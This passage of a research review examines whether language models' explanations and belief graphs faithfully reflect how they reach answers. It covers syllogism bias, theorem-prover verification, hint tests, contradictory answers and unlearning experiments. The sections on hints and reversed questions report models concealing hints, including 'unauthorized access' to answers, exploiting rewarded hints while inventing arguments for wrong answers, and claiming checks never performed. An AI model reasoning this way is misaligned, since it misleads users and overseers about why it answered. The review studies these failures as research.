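Newer models show much less of this bias if they reason before giving a verdict. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, wrote 1,280 syllogisms about things like dogs and labradors, covering every form that a syllogism can take. When Qwen2.5-32B gave an immediate verdict, it was right about all the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 60.9% of the valid arguments with false ones. For invalid arguments, its accuracy was 98.0% with a false conclusion and 67.5% with a true one. They averaged the two gaps to get the *content effect*:

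content effect = ½ × [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] ≈ 35 percentage points

The effect fell to about 10 points when the model reasoned first. For Qwen3-14B, a newer and smaller model, it fell from 21 points to about 1.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely cause inside the models. The activity pattern that separates "valid" from "invalid" verdicts resembles the one that separates "true" from "false". When they added the pattern for "true" to a model's activity, its verdicts about validity changed.

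In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms. On average, accuracy was 11 points higher when logic and believability agreed than when they conflicted. The difference was under 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B, about 8 for DeepSeek V3.1, and 47 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

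The large differences are poor evidence of belief bias. Half of the 160 syllogisms use nonsense words like "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues group their conclusions with the unbelievable ones, so most of the cases where logic and believability "agree" are invalid arguments, and most of the cases where they "conflict" are valid ones. A program that rejected every argument would correctly judge 64 of the 82 cases in the first group and 20 of the 78 in the second, a "belief bias" of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B rejected most valid arguments, so its 47-point difference may have little to do with belief. The small differences are more trustworthy, because those four models were right at least 99% of the time and had little room for bias of any kind.

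On textbook syllogisms, the best models of 2025 were nearly free of the bias towards judging a step by whether its conclusion is true. Belief graphs require something more like reasoning with exceptions, and *DERELAB* found GPT-5.1 strongly biased towards its earlier conclusions in that kind of reasoning, which is a slightly different bias. Anyone building a belief graph today should at least let the model reason before it scores a link, instead of taking an immediate verdict as Entailer did.

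### Scoring truth and validity separately

A model that judges steps by their conclusions will do well on a test in which every valid step has a true conclusion and every invalid step a false one. Clark and colleagues designed BaRDa to avoid this. It has 3,000 steps, 1,787 of them valid, and many of the valid steps contain false statements while many of the invalid ones contain only true statements. The table shows a step of each kind and how often GPT-4 judged that kind correctly:

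| Kind of step | Example | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, all statements true | Magnets pick up steel objects, and a paperclip is made of steel. So magnets pick up paperclips. | 92.1% |
| Valid, with a false statement | Magnets pick up wooden objects, and a pencil is made of wood. So magnets pick up pencils. | 75.2% |
| Invalid, all statements true | Galaxies are celestial bodies, and stars are celestial bodies. So galaxies have stars. | 42.1% |
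| Invalid, with a false statement | Armour is made of metal, and metal conducts electricity. So armour conducts water. | 90.0% |

The pencil step is valid even though its premise is false, because if magnets did pick up wood, they would pick up pencils. Every statement about galaxies is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because two things can both be celestial bodies without one containing the other. The premises about armour are true and would support the conclusion that it conducts electricity, but they are irrelevant to a conclusion about water.

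GPT-4 wrongly accepted 58% of the invalid steps in which every statement was true, but only 10% of those with a false statement. In a belief graph, such mistakes would mostly affect proofs of correct answers. A reader who checks the premises and the answer will find nothing false and may not notice that the premises don't support the answer.

Some of the difference may come from difficulty rather than bias. Unlike the arguments about students, the steps in BaRDa are not matched pairs, so the invalid steps with true statements may be harder to judge. For example, one step goes from metal conducting heat to armour conducting electricity, and anyone who knows that good conductors of heat usually conduct electricity can supply the missing premise without noticing.

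Overall, GPT-4 judged 87.1% of the statements and 79.2% of the steps correctly. A small version of GPT-3 called nearly every step valid, including almost 90% of the invalid steps whose statements were true. It also called nearly every statement true, so it scored higher than GPT-4 on a consistency measure like REFLEX's (98.1% against 93.1%). A high consistency score is therefore not evidence that a model can tell whether a step is valid.

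The labels in BaRDa are imperfect, even though Clark and colleagues selected the crowdsourced steps on which people agreed most. They admit that reasonable people could disagree about whether plutonium must be dangerous if it is radioactive but not fissile. One of their illustrations wrongly labels "Phobos orbits Mars" as false.

### Stricter judgements by people

Clearer instructions might help people agree more about links. Weir and colleagues had criticised the loose labels in Entailer's training data, and they wrote a rubric based on informal logic, the study of everyday arguments. Annotators rate each premise from 1 to 5 for relevance and redundancy, and for truth if the premise is a matter of common knowledge. Then they rate whether the premises together are *sufficient* to make the conclusion reasonable. More than 30 conditions limit the final rating, and a step needs at least a 4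 to pass.

The conclusion of one step is that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises are that the canyon's changes include becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. All three premises got full marks for truth, but the step got only 2 for sufficiency because none of them connects erosion to the widening.

Four of the researchers used the rubric to label about 1,000 steps written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. They agreed 79% of the time (0.53 after correcting for chance), noticeably more than the annotators of the Entailer data. Only 27% of the steps passed, a much smaller share than in the Entailer data, and about half had at least one irrelevant premise. The two datasets contain different steps, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the rubric, but the difference suggests that many links in belief graphs would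 fail a careful reading.

The models were not very good at applying the rubric. On a scale up to 100 that penalises wrongly accepting a step more than wrongly rejecting one, GPT-4 scored 59 on science questions and 53 on questions about Wikipedia articles. A much smaller model trained on GPT-4's ratings scored 66 and 56. When Weir and colleagues used models trained this way to filter steps in their own proof-building system, its accuracy on EntailmentBank questions rose from 72.8% to 79.2%. GPT-4 also rated the system's proofs higher, but it had supplied the training labels, so part of that gain may only reflect the filters' agreement with GPT-4.

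The rubric also mixes truth with validity, whereas BaRDa separates them. On the science questions, a false premise lowers the sufficiency rating, and no step towards a wrong answer passed. This makes the rubric suitable for filtering for good arguments, but less useful for studying mistakes that rest on valid steps, like the one about spiders.

### Checking the links with a theorem prover

A *theorem prover* is a program that checks by exact rules whether a conclusion follows from premises, so how believable the statements are does not affect its result. It only accepts formal logic, so a language model first has to translate the English sentences.

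In *Explanation-Refiner*, the system that Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, built, the process goes like this:

1. A language model translates the premise, the explanation and the conclusion into the language of a prover called Isabelle. For example, "a violin is an instrument" becomes ∀x (Violin(x) → Instrument(x)), meaning that anything that is a violin is an instrument.
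2. If Isabelle finds errors in the formal grammar, the model tries to correct them.
3. The model writes a proof, such as one from "a woman is playing the violin" to "a woman is playing an instrument", and Isabelle checks it.
4. If a step fails, the model sees which one and rewrites the explanation. The cycle can repeat up to ten times.

The researchers started with explanations from three datasets and used GPT-4 as the language model:

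| Dataset | Sentences per explanation | Verified at first | Verified after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 1 | 36% | 84% |
| QASC | usually 2 | 12% | 55% |
| WorldTree | 1 to 16 | 2% | 37% |

Many explanations failed at first only because of grammatical errors in the translation, so the low starting figures don't mean that most of the explanations were bad. The system successfully refined 7% of the e-SNLI explanations when Llama 2 70B did all the work, and 65% when GPT-4 did the translating and Llama did the rest. Current models would presumably do better at both the translation and the other steps.

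*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) improves the translation by analysing the grammar of each sentence first. It also turns the formal versions back into English, making it easier to see what a translation has lost. The new system needed 31% to 59% fewer calls to a language model, depending on the dataset.

Formal checking works best when the sentences have a fixed form. SemEval-2026 Task 11 was a competition to judge whether syllogisms are valid, regardless of their content. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on its basic task by having a program and a language model identify each syllogism's form, then looking that form up in a list of the 24 valid ones. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that takes a vote among five model-based classifiers and uses a formal solver only when the vote is three to two. In *UFAL-CUNI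 at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a prover also identifies irrelevant premises by testing which ones make no difference to validity. This test would be useful in a belief graph, but most rules in such graphs are not syllogisms and have no list of valid forms.

A prover checks only the formal version of an argument. Suppose a model translates both "conducts heat" and "conducts electricity" as Conducts(x). The prover would then accept the invalid step from "metal conducts heat" to "metal armour conducts electricity". If the model instead translated "is made of metal" and "is metallic" as unrelated properties, the prover would reject a valid argument that uses both.

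Even when the translation is accurate, most everyday arguments fail a strict entailment test because people leave out obvious premises. In Quan and colleagues' system, a language model adds the missing premises so that the prover can complete the proof. For a belief graph, one would also have to check whether the model being tested accepts each added premise, since otherwise the proof might rest on statements that model rejects.

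Generics such as "birds fly" are especially hard to formalise. The simplest translation is that every bird flies, from which a prover can validly derive the false conclusion that kiwis fly. A model can also overgeneralise when it rewrites an argument to make it strictly valid. One rewritten explanation contained the sentence "All tetrapods are defined to have four limbs", which is false of snakes. Such mistakes were rare. About 2% of GPT-4's rewritten explanations for QASC contained a false sentence, and human reviewers found none in the other two datasets.

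Even a perfect translation of a complete argument into formal logic would not show whether a model used that argument to reach its answer. Quan and colleagues started with explanations that people had written for answers already known to be correct, and had a model revise them until the theorem prover Isabelle accepted them. The proofs would be just as valid if a model had reached the answers in some other way.

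## Evidence from changed prompts: are the reasons supplied afterwards?

Asking a model why kiwis cannot fly gives it the answer to defend. Belief graphs also start with questions of this kind. In REFLEX, Kassner and colleagues ask the model why each candidate answer might be true, and the model gives reasons for false candidates as well as true ones.

Tafjord and colleagues relied on this to get the bad proofs in Entailer's training data, such as the one about the rabbit with six legs. The model produced one for every wrong option they gave it, 3,939 in all.

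Maieutic prompting does this deliberately for every claim. Jung and colleagues require the model to "post-hoc rationalize" both "true" and "false", because they expect that a model told to defend an answer may mention something it otherwise wouldn't, and that its explanation will be less bland. This makes sense for collecting arguments and then choosing between them, but it doesn't help explain why the model preferred one answer before anyone asked for arguments.

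Checking the premises afterwards doesn't show whether the model relied on them either. In the kiwi example, a model that relied on the phrase "flightless kiwi" and one that relied on the facts about ratites could produce identical graphs. The checks can remove a premise that the model rejects, but not a true premise that had no effect on the answer. A model that has learned more facts can generate more true premises for a correct answer, whatever produced that answer.

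### How the answer shapes the reasons

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much a known answer steers the reasoning that leads up to it. They gave a small Qwen3 model questions that people had put to chatbots, together with answers from a larger model, and had it write the reasoning in between. One of their measures compares the model's uncertainty about each next word with and without the answer in view:

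steering = average of (uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with the answer)

If the model would give two words a probability of one half each without the answer, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If including the answer makes one of them certain, the uncertainty falls to 0, so the answer has contributed 1 bit of steering at that word.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of words its reasoning shared with the answer, but increased the steering. Peng and colleagues compare this to a person who is told not to think of something and has to keep it in mind to avoid it. They did better by having the model first write an abstract outline, with steps such as "plan" and "infer", and then fill it in.

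This suggests a risk in fixing Entailer's near-tautologies by forbidding premises that repeat the hypothesis. The premises might then look more independent of the answer while depending on it more. But the answers in this experiment came from another model, so the results show how an answer affects the reasons written for it, not how a model reaches its own answers.

Reasons given after an answer can also be accurate. A person who explains a decision the next day may correctly remember how they made it. In *post-hoc rationalisation*, the reasons fit the answer but something else produced it. To detect this, researchers need to know something about what produced the answer, and the easiest way is to introduce a cause themselves.

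### Hints that the model does not mention

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer. For some hints, the researchers told the model that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. For others, they put the answer in what looked like the question's metadata, or told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. When a hint had influenced the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

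Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers then trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning. It began to mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this over 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often made up a case for the wrong answer. For example, a model asked which of four things increases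 the risk of cancer might argue at length for fish because a hint had pointed to fish.

That example resembles Entailer defending a wrong option, because in both cases the model argues for an answer that came from outside it. But the Anthropic models wrote their arguments as if they were working out the answer.

Newer models seem to mention hints more often, though by how much is unclear. *Lie to Me* reports tests on 12 open-weight models, some released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and 73.1% for MiniMax-M2.5. A model's size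 was almost unrelated to its rate.

DeepSeek R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Anthropic found for it. The new hints were more explicit and all wrong, whereas some of Anthropic's were right. A wrong hint may give a model more to explain.

The rates also depend on how the reasoning is judged. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning *relied on* the hint. A second method first accepted any reasoning that contained a phrase such as "the professor believes", then sent the rest to a panel of models. It gave R1 a rate of 94.8% and raised the average for all the models from 69.7% to 82.6%. The two methods differed most on the professor hint, where Sonnet 4 gave 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%. The models seem to have nearly always mentioned the professor, but in about half of the cases they then argued for the answer as if the professor's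 opinion were irrelevant.

Among the hints that added text, models acknowledged unauthorized access most often (79.4%) and a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation least often (35.5%).

The most important result for belief graphs is that, by a rougher keyword count, the hint came up in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Final answers are often brief, so some of the gap is probably harmless, but it still suggests that an account written after the answer is settled leaves out more than the earlier reasoning does.

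### The same answer to opposite questions

Hints are artificial, since few real questions include the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalisation without them. They asked models to compare two things, such as the lengths of two books, and then asked the same question in a separate conversation with the order reversed. A model that answers yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" has contradicted itself, and it has usually given a plausible argument each time.

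In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered no when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, arguing that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200.

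They tested 4,834 such pairs, with ten answers to each question. To separate rationalisation from ignorance, they counted a pair only if it met all of these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On similar questions, the model leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one where that lean pointed to the wrong answer.

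| Model | Pairs that met the conditions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest figure amounts to two pairs and comes from Claude with a small thinking budget. The rate was slightly higher with the largest budget. Many of the extra failures were on questions that Claude had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, but with the larger budget it made up reasons to answer yes or no.

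Rationalisation might not explain all of these pairs, because changing the order of a question might change which facts the model recalls, and the answer might then follow from those facts. A model that recalls a film's release date as 1994 in one conversation and 1997 in another could reason properly both times and still contradict itself. Arcuschin and colleagues checked for this in the eight models with at least 30 such pairs. In the typical model, only the facts changed in 52% of the pairs, and only the argument changed in another 18%, as with the salt flat. They suspect that the changes of fact are motivated too, since the model tends to get the fact right for one question and wrong for the other. That is possible, but only the 18% clearly rule out a difference in recall as the explanation.

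Some of the questions may also be ambiguous. Arcuschin and colleagues first found rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, which fell to the current range when they improved their filter for ambiguity. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, so rates well below 2%, like those of the best models, could come entirely from ambiguous questions.

But a rate near zero doesn't mean that a model's stated reasons produced its answers. This test detects only rationalisation in favour of "yes" or "no". The model that learned "flightless kiwi" as a phrase would answer every version of the question correctly and explain each answer with ratites. It would pass the test even though its explanations never described how it reached its answers.

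Arcuschin and colleagues also found correct answers that the written reasoning didn't justify. One competition problem asks for which whole numbers *n* the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of values for *n* = 2, found that they didn't satisfy the equation, and claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

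Entailer has a check meant to discard steps like this one, where the model rejects the inference when asked about it. Discarding the step would improve the argument in the graph, but if the model really had guessed from one failed example, the graph would less accurately show how it reached its answer.

### What these tests measure

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that all of these experiments test self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because each changes some text and checks whether the model's outputs still fit together. A faithful model should pass such a test, but a model that uses one process to answer and an unrelated one to explain could also pass.

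To support this, they ran eight existing tests on 11 models. If the tests all measured faithfulness, they ought to agree. The table gives the share of explanations that passed for two of the models, on 100 questions about whether one sentence entails another:

| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest an answer. If the model switches, the reasoning must mention the suggestion. | 1% | 100% |
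| Cut the reasoning short. The answer must change. | 53% | 0% |
| Put a mistake into the reasoning. The answer must change. | 58% | 0% |
| Insert words into the question. If the answer changes, the explanation must mention them. | 65% | 58% |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, mostly gave the same answer no matter how the text changed. It therefore got a perfect score on the first test, which a model can pass by keeping its answer, and zero on the two tests that require the answer to change. Neither score is a good measure of how well GPT-2 explained its answers.

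The objection is strongest against good scores. Bad scores on a hint test are more informative than Parcalabescu and Frank allow. The researchers added the hint and saw the answer move to the hinted option, so apart from chance switches they know one real cause of the answer. The test can therefore count against an explanation that omits the hint, but it can do little to confirm one that mentions it, since the rest of the explanation may still be wrong. REFLEX's consistency score can't even count against an explanation, because it involves no known cause.

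Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that gets a little closer to the model's workings. They hide random parts of the question to estimate how much each word contributes to the answer, do the same for the explanation, and compare the two patterns. A score of 1 means the same words mattered in the same proportions, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. For explanations given after the answer, the 11 models' average scores on the entailment questions ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, so the two patterns were almost unrelated. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and Parcalabescu and Frank still describe the result as a measure of self-consistency. But a belief graph is also an explanation given after the answer, and nobody seems to have compared one with its answer in this way.

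### Can reasoning leave out the hint and still be accurate?

Other critics think the hint tests are too harsh. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an explanation must compress an enormous computation into a few sentences, so it always leaves something out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false.

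They first reproduced the usual result. Three small models left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. They then replaced the reasoning in the same cases with three dots, and the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and up to 60% of the time in one. Many of these cases also counted as faithful under a test that makes the model unlearn single steps of the reasoning. The reasoning therefore often affected the answer even when it left out the hint.

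Their second argument is that models do mention the hint when sampled enough times. They sampled 128 chains of thought per question and estimated the probability that at least one out of *k* would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this probability reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at *k* = 16, though it stayed below 50% for the other two small models. It hardly rose with the metadata hint or with a hint that marked the answer with black squares.

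This is much weaker evidence than it looks. The chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts unless success is impossible. If each chain of thought had an independent 13.4% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.134)¹⁶ ≈ 0.90

A model that leaves out the professor 87% of the time would therefore get the same score. Zaman and Srivastava admit that the measure can't show, for any one question, whether the hint shaped every attempt or the model was only occasionally faithful. They argue that occasional faithfulness would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but it wouldn't if the starting rates differ. At 0.1% per attempt, the figure after 16 attempts is only 1.6%, which would look flat on a graph.

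The model that judged whether a hint had been mentioned was also unreliable. According to the researchers' labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on cases that contained no words from the hint, and the findings held. But the sampling measure counts a success if the model reports a mention in any one of 16 attempts, so false reports could inflate the measure.

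Their best evidence comes from separating the two routes by which a hint could change the answer. It could act directly, or it could change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To separate them, they mixed the question from one run with the reasoning from another:

direct effect = P(question with hint, old reasoning) − P(question without hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = P(question without hint, new reasoning) − P(question without hint, old reasoning)

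P is the probability of the hinted answer, and the "new" reasoning is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. In an invented example, adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises P from 0.10 to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Leaving the hint out but replacing the old reasoning with the new raises P from 0.10 to 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The metadata hint, which states the answer, worked mostly by the direct route, while the black squares worked mostly through the reasoning. But when a larger model, Qwen3-32B, received the metadata hint, its new reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

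These results show that reasoning which omits a hint can still affect the answer, but they don't show that it explains the answer accurately. If a model writes a one-sided case for option C because a professor favoured C, any reader of that case, including the model itself, will lean towards C. In terms of the conditions that Barez and colleagues set out, the steps matter causally, but the account omits a critical cause, the professor's opinion, which determined what the text would argue.

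Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. Whether the omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone checking the argument for C can ignore the professor's opinion, but someone predicting the model's answer when the professor favours D has to take it into account.

### When the reasoning comes too late to matter

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a more direct test of timing, which cuts off the chain of thought after each sentence and asks for the answer at once. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, that answer was probably fixed before the model generated the remaining sentences.

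A simpler version of the test compares a model's answers with and without reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that the two answers agree mostly on questions where the model had a strong belief to begin with. This complicates the use of belief graphs, because a model's "yes" is the best evidence of belief on well-known facts, where reasoning is also least likely to have changed the answer.

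### From written reasoning to belief graphs

The sentences in a graph like REFLEX's cannot have influenced the model's first answer, whereas a chain of thought can influence an answer because the model has it in context when answering. REFLEX has the model score "giraffes give live birth" before the model writes any premises for that statement, and it asks each later question separately. The facts behind the premises may still have influenced the answer, since a model can use what it has learned about mammals without writing it down.

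For the same reason, a graph would do worse than a chain of thought on a hint test. Suppose someone adds a professor's opinion to the question about live birth, and the model switches its answer to the spider. A chain of thought could mention the opinion, but the graph could not, because REFLEX prompts for premises using only the hypothesis.

Graphs should do better with reversed comparisons. If both versions of a question go into one graph and the model gives a film a different release date in each answer, the dates will contradict each other, as long as the graph includes the rule that a film has only one. This would reveal a kind of rationalisation that a reader of either answer alone would miss. The solver would then remove the contradiction, so anyone looking for rationalisation would need to examine the graph before that repair.

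REFLEX's repaired graph determines the system's final answer but has no effect on the language model. If a designer put the graph into the prompt and asked the model again, the graph would work like a chain of thought. It could influence the new answer, and researchers could test whether it did by deleting premises or replacing them with dots. This test would not explain the first answer. To find out whether that answer depended on kiwis being ratites, researchers would have to change what the model has learned about ratites and ask the original question again.

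## Evidence from edited weights: does changing a premise change the answer?

The model learned in training that kiwis are ratites, so it may still use that fact after we delete the sentence "kiwis are ratites" from a prompt, even on a question that never mentions ratites. If the answer stays the same after the deletion, it did not depend on the sentence, but it may still depend on the fact.

Changing the weights tests the route claim more directly. Removing what the model has learned about ratites should weaken or change its answer that kiwis cannot fly if the answer depends on that knowledge, but not if it comes from the phrase "flightless kiwi". In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) call an explanation that passes this kind of test *parametrically* faithful, after the model's parameters, or weights.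 They use *contextual* faithfulness for what tests measure when they change only the prompt text.

Editing a network's weights is less precise than editing a prompt. Many facts share the same weights, so an edit aimed at ratites might also change the model's answers about Portugal. If the answer about kiwis changes too, it may be because of those shared weights, not because the model inferred the answer from the edited fact.

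### Drawing a graph by editing

Hase and colleagues encountered this problem in 2021. They used RoBERTa-base, which labelled statements true or false, and BART-base, which wrote short answers. Both models have between 100 and 150 million parameters, so their scores are only of historical interest.

Before drawing any graph, Hase and colleagues checked whether BART's answers behaved like beliefs. On one dataset, BART gave the same answer to a question and its paraphrase (such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?") 69.5% of the time. On a dataset of short prompts about people, the figure was only 25.8%. But BART got just 21% of the questions and 10% of the prompts right. On questions it got right, it was consistent 91.8% of the time, so the low averages mostly reflect guessing.

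Hase and colleagues had RoBERTa label pairs such as "a viper is a vertebrate" and "a viper has a brain", where the fact about vertebrates implies the claim about brains. When RoBERTa labelled the fact correctly, it also labelled the claim correctly 85.6% of the time. A consistent model that denied that vipers have brains would also deny that they are vertebrates, but when RoBERTa got the claim wrong, it rejected the fact only 16.5% of the time.

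Both scores, though very different, reflect the same weak connection between RoBERTa's labels for facts and its labels for claims. RoBERTa labelled about 84% of all claims correctly and rejected about 6% of all facts, so it would have scored about 84% and 6% if those labels had been unrelated. It did slightly better on both.

To build their edit-based graphs, Hase and colleagues trained RoBERTa further to reverse its label on each statement in turn, then drew arrows from that statement to the others whose labels changed. They did this for FEVER, a collection of true and false factual claims, and for LeapOfThought, the source of the viper example.

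| | FEVER | LeapOfThought |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 10,444 | 8,642 |
| Arrows | 1.88 million | 9.71 million |
| Share of possible arrows | 1.7% | 13.0% |
| Other labels changed by the average edit | 180 | 1,124 |
| Transitivity | 66.6% | 24.4% |

In the parts of the graphs they examined, they saw no reason why some statements were connected and others weren't, and they call the pattern "essentially random". In one example, reversing the model's label for a statement about which album the song "Hot Right Now" is on also changed its label for a statement about who wrote *Despicable Me 2*.

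*Transitivity* is how often there is an arrow from A to C, given arrows from A to B and from B to C. Hase and colleagues would expect 100% from a logically consistent model, unless changing A also changes some other belief that affects how B and C are related. I doubt that the measure shows much about logic, because the labels of 5% of the LeapOfThought statements changed in more than 60% of the edits. If C is one of these statements, there will probably be an arrow from A to C whatever A is about. High transitivity could therefore result from labels that change easily.

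In a perfectly logical model, the graph would have arrows from conclusions to premises. If an edit makes the model deny that vipers have brains, the model should also stop accepting that they are vertebrates. But if an edit makes it deny that vipers are vertebrates, it can still accept that they have brains, since an octopus has a brain without being a vertebrate. Logic therefore does not require an arrow from the premise to the conclusion. Such an arrow shows that the model's acceptance of the conclusion depended on the premise, which is the evidence needed for the route claim.

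### Is the disorder in the beliefs or in the editing?

Some of the disorder comes from the editing. Besides ordinary training, Hase and colleagues tried a separate network trained to make edits. When they trained this editor with a penalty for changing other labels, correcting one FEVER claim left 98.3% of the other labels unchanged. Without the penalty, it left only 40.4% unchanged. A graph drawn with the editor trained without the penalty would contain over half of all possible arrows, although the model being edited was the same.

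The kind of edit also seems to matter. When Hase and colleagues used ordinary training to correct only RoBERTa's mistakes, an edit changed 4.5% of the other LeapOfThought labels. In the graph, where most edits made a correct label wrong, an edit changed 13%.

The model's wrong labels also changed more often than its correct ones, perhaps because they were only guesses. On FEVER, labels that were wrong to begin with changed after about 4% of edits, compared with 2.5% for correct ones. BART's answers to questions changed after 25% of edits when they were wrong to begin with and 4% when they were correct.

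Correcting a fact in a model can also correct its answers about what follows from that fact. When Hase and colleagues edited RoBERTa to accept a fact it had wrongly rejected, the share of the fact's consequences that it labelled correctly rose from 58.3% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on other statements fell by about one point.

An arrow in these graphs shows that an edit changed a label, but not whether another edit of the same size would also have changed it. The graphs would be more informative if they kept an arrow only when the same label rarely changed after edits to unrelated statements.

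### Unlearning one step of the reasoning

Tutek and colleagues made a much more focused test. They didn't edit thousands of statements and look for patterns. They started from the reasons a model had given for one answer:

1. The model writes a chain of thought for a multiple-choice question, and a program splits it into sentences. The average chain had between six and nine steps, depending on the dataset.
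2. The researchers train the model to make one of these steps less likely, which they call *unlearning* it. The training targets only content words such as nouns, verbs and numbers, because models had otherwise tended to lose the ability to write out reasoning at all.
3. They ask the original question again and have the model answer immediately, without any reasoning text.
4. They go back to the original model and repeat this with the next step.

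Since the model answers without writing anything first, it can't copy the missing step from its own text. This also makes the test more relevant to belief graphs than most tests of chain of thought, because REFLEX is designed to support answers that a model gives directly. Tutek and colleagues used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, because otherwise the reasoning might lead to a different answer from the one being tested.

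The experiments used two Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini. The questions, about 230 from each source, came from OpenBookQA, the science test ARC-Challenge, a set about sports, and StrategyQA, which has questions such as "Would Eminem perform well at the International Mathematical Olympiad?"

The *hard* measure counts a whole chain as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. The *soft* measure gives each step its own score:

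step score = P(original answer before unlearning) − P(original answer after unlearning)

If unlearning a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.90 to 0.35, the step scores 0.55. A negative score means that unlearning the step raised that probability.

Tutek and colleagues used three controls. They checked that unlearning worked, and found that it reduced the step's probability by an average of 19% to 72%, depending on the model and dataset. They asked each edited model 20 other questions from the same dataset, and an average of 0.5% to 5.2% of the answers changed. They also tested general knowledge on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where scores changed by at most 0.3 points.

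The table shows how often unlearning changed the answer. The first figure is the share of chains with at least one decisive step, and the figure in brackets is the share of all steps that were decisive.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40% (20%) | 44% (19%) | 29% (13%) | 31% (14%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% (24%) | 69% (30%) | 65% (26%) | 71% (27%) |
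| Mistral 7B | 40% (23%) | 60% (32%) | 45% (21%) | 48% (22%) |
| Phi-3-mini | 39% (16%) | 46% (21%) | 54% (25%) | 22% (8%) |

A comparison experiment put a mistake into one step of the written reasoning and left the weights unchanged. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, this changed the answer for fewer chains than unlearning did. We'd expect this if models can often recover a fact altered in the text.

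### What a changed answer shows

Tutek and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound on how often the reasoning is faithful. If unlearning a step doesn't change the answer, there are three possible explanations:

- The unlearning failed to remove the knowledge the model was using.
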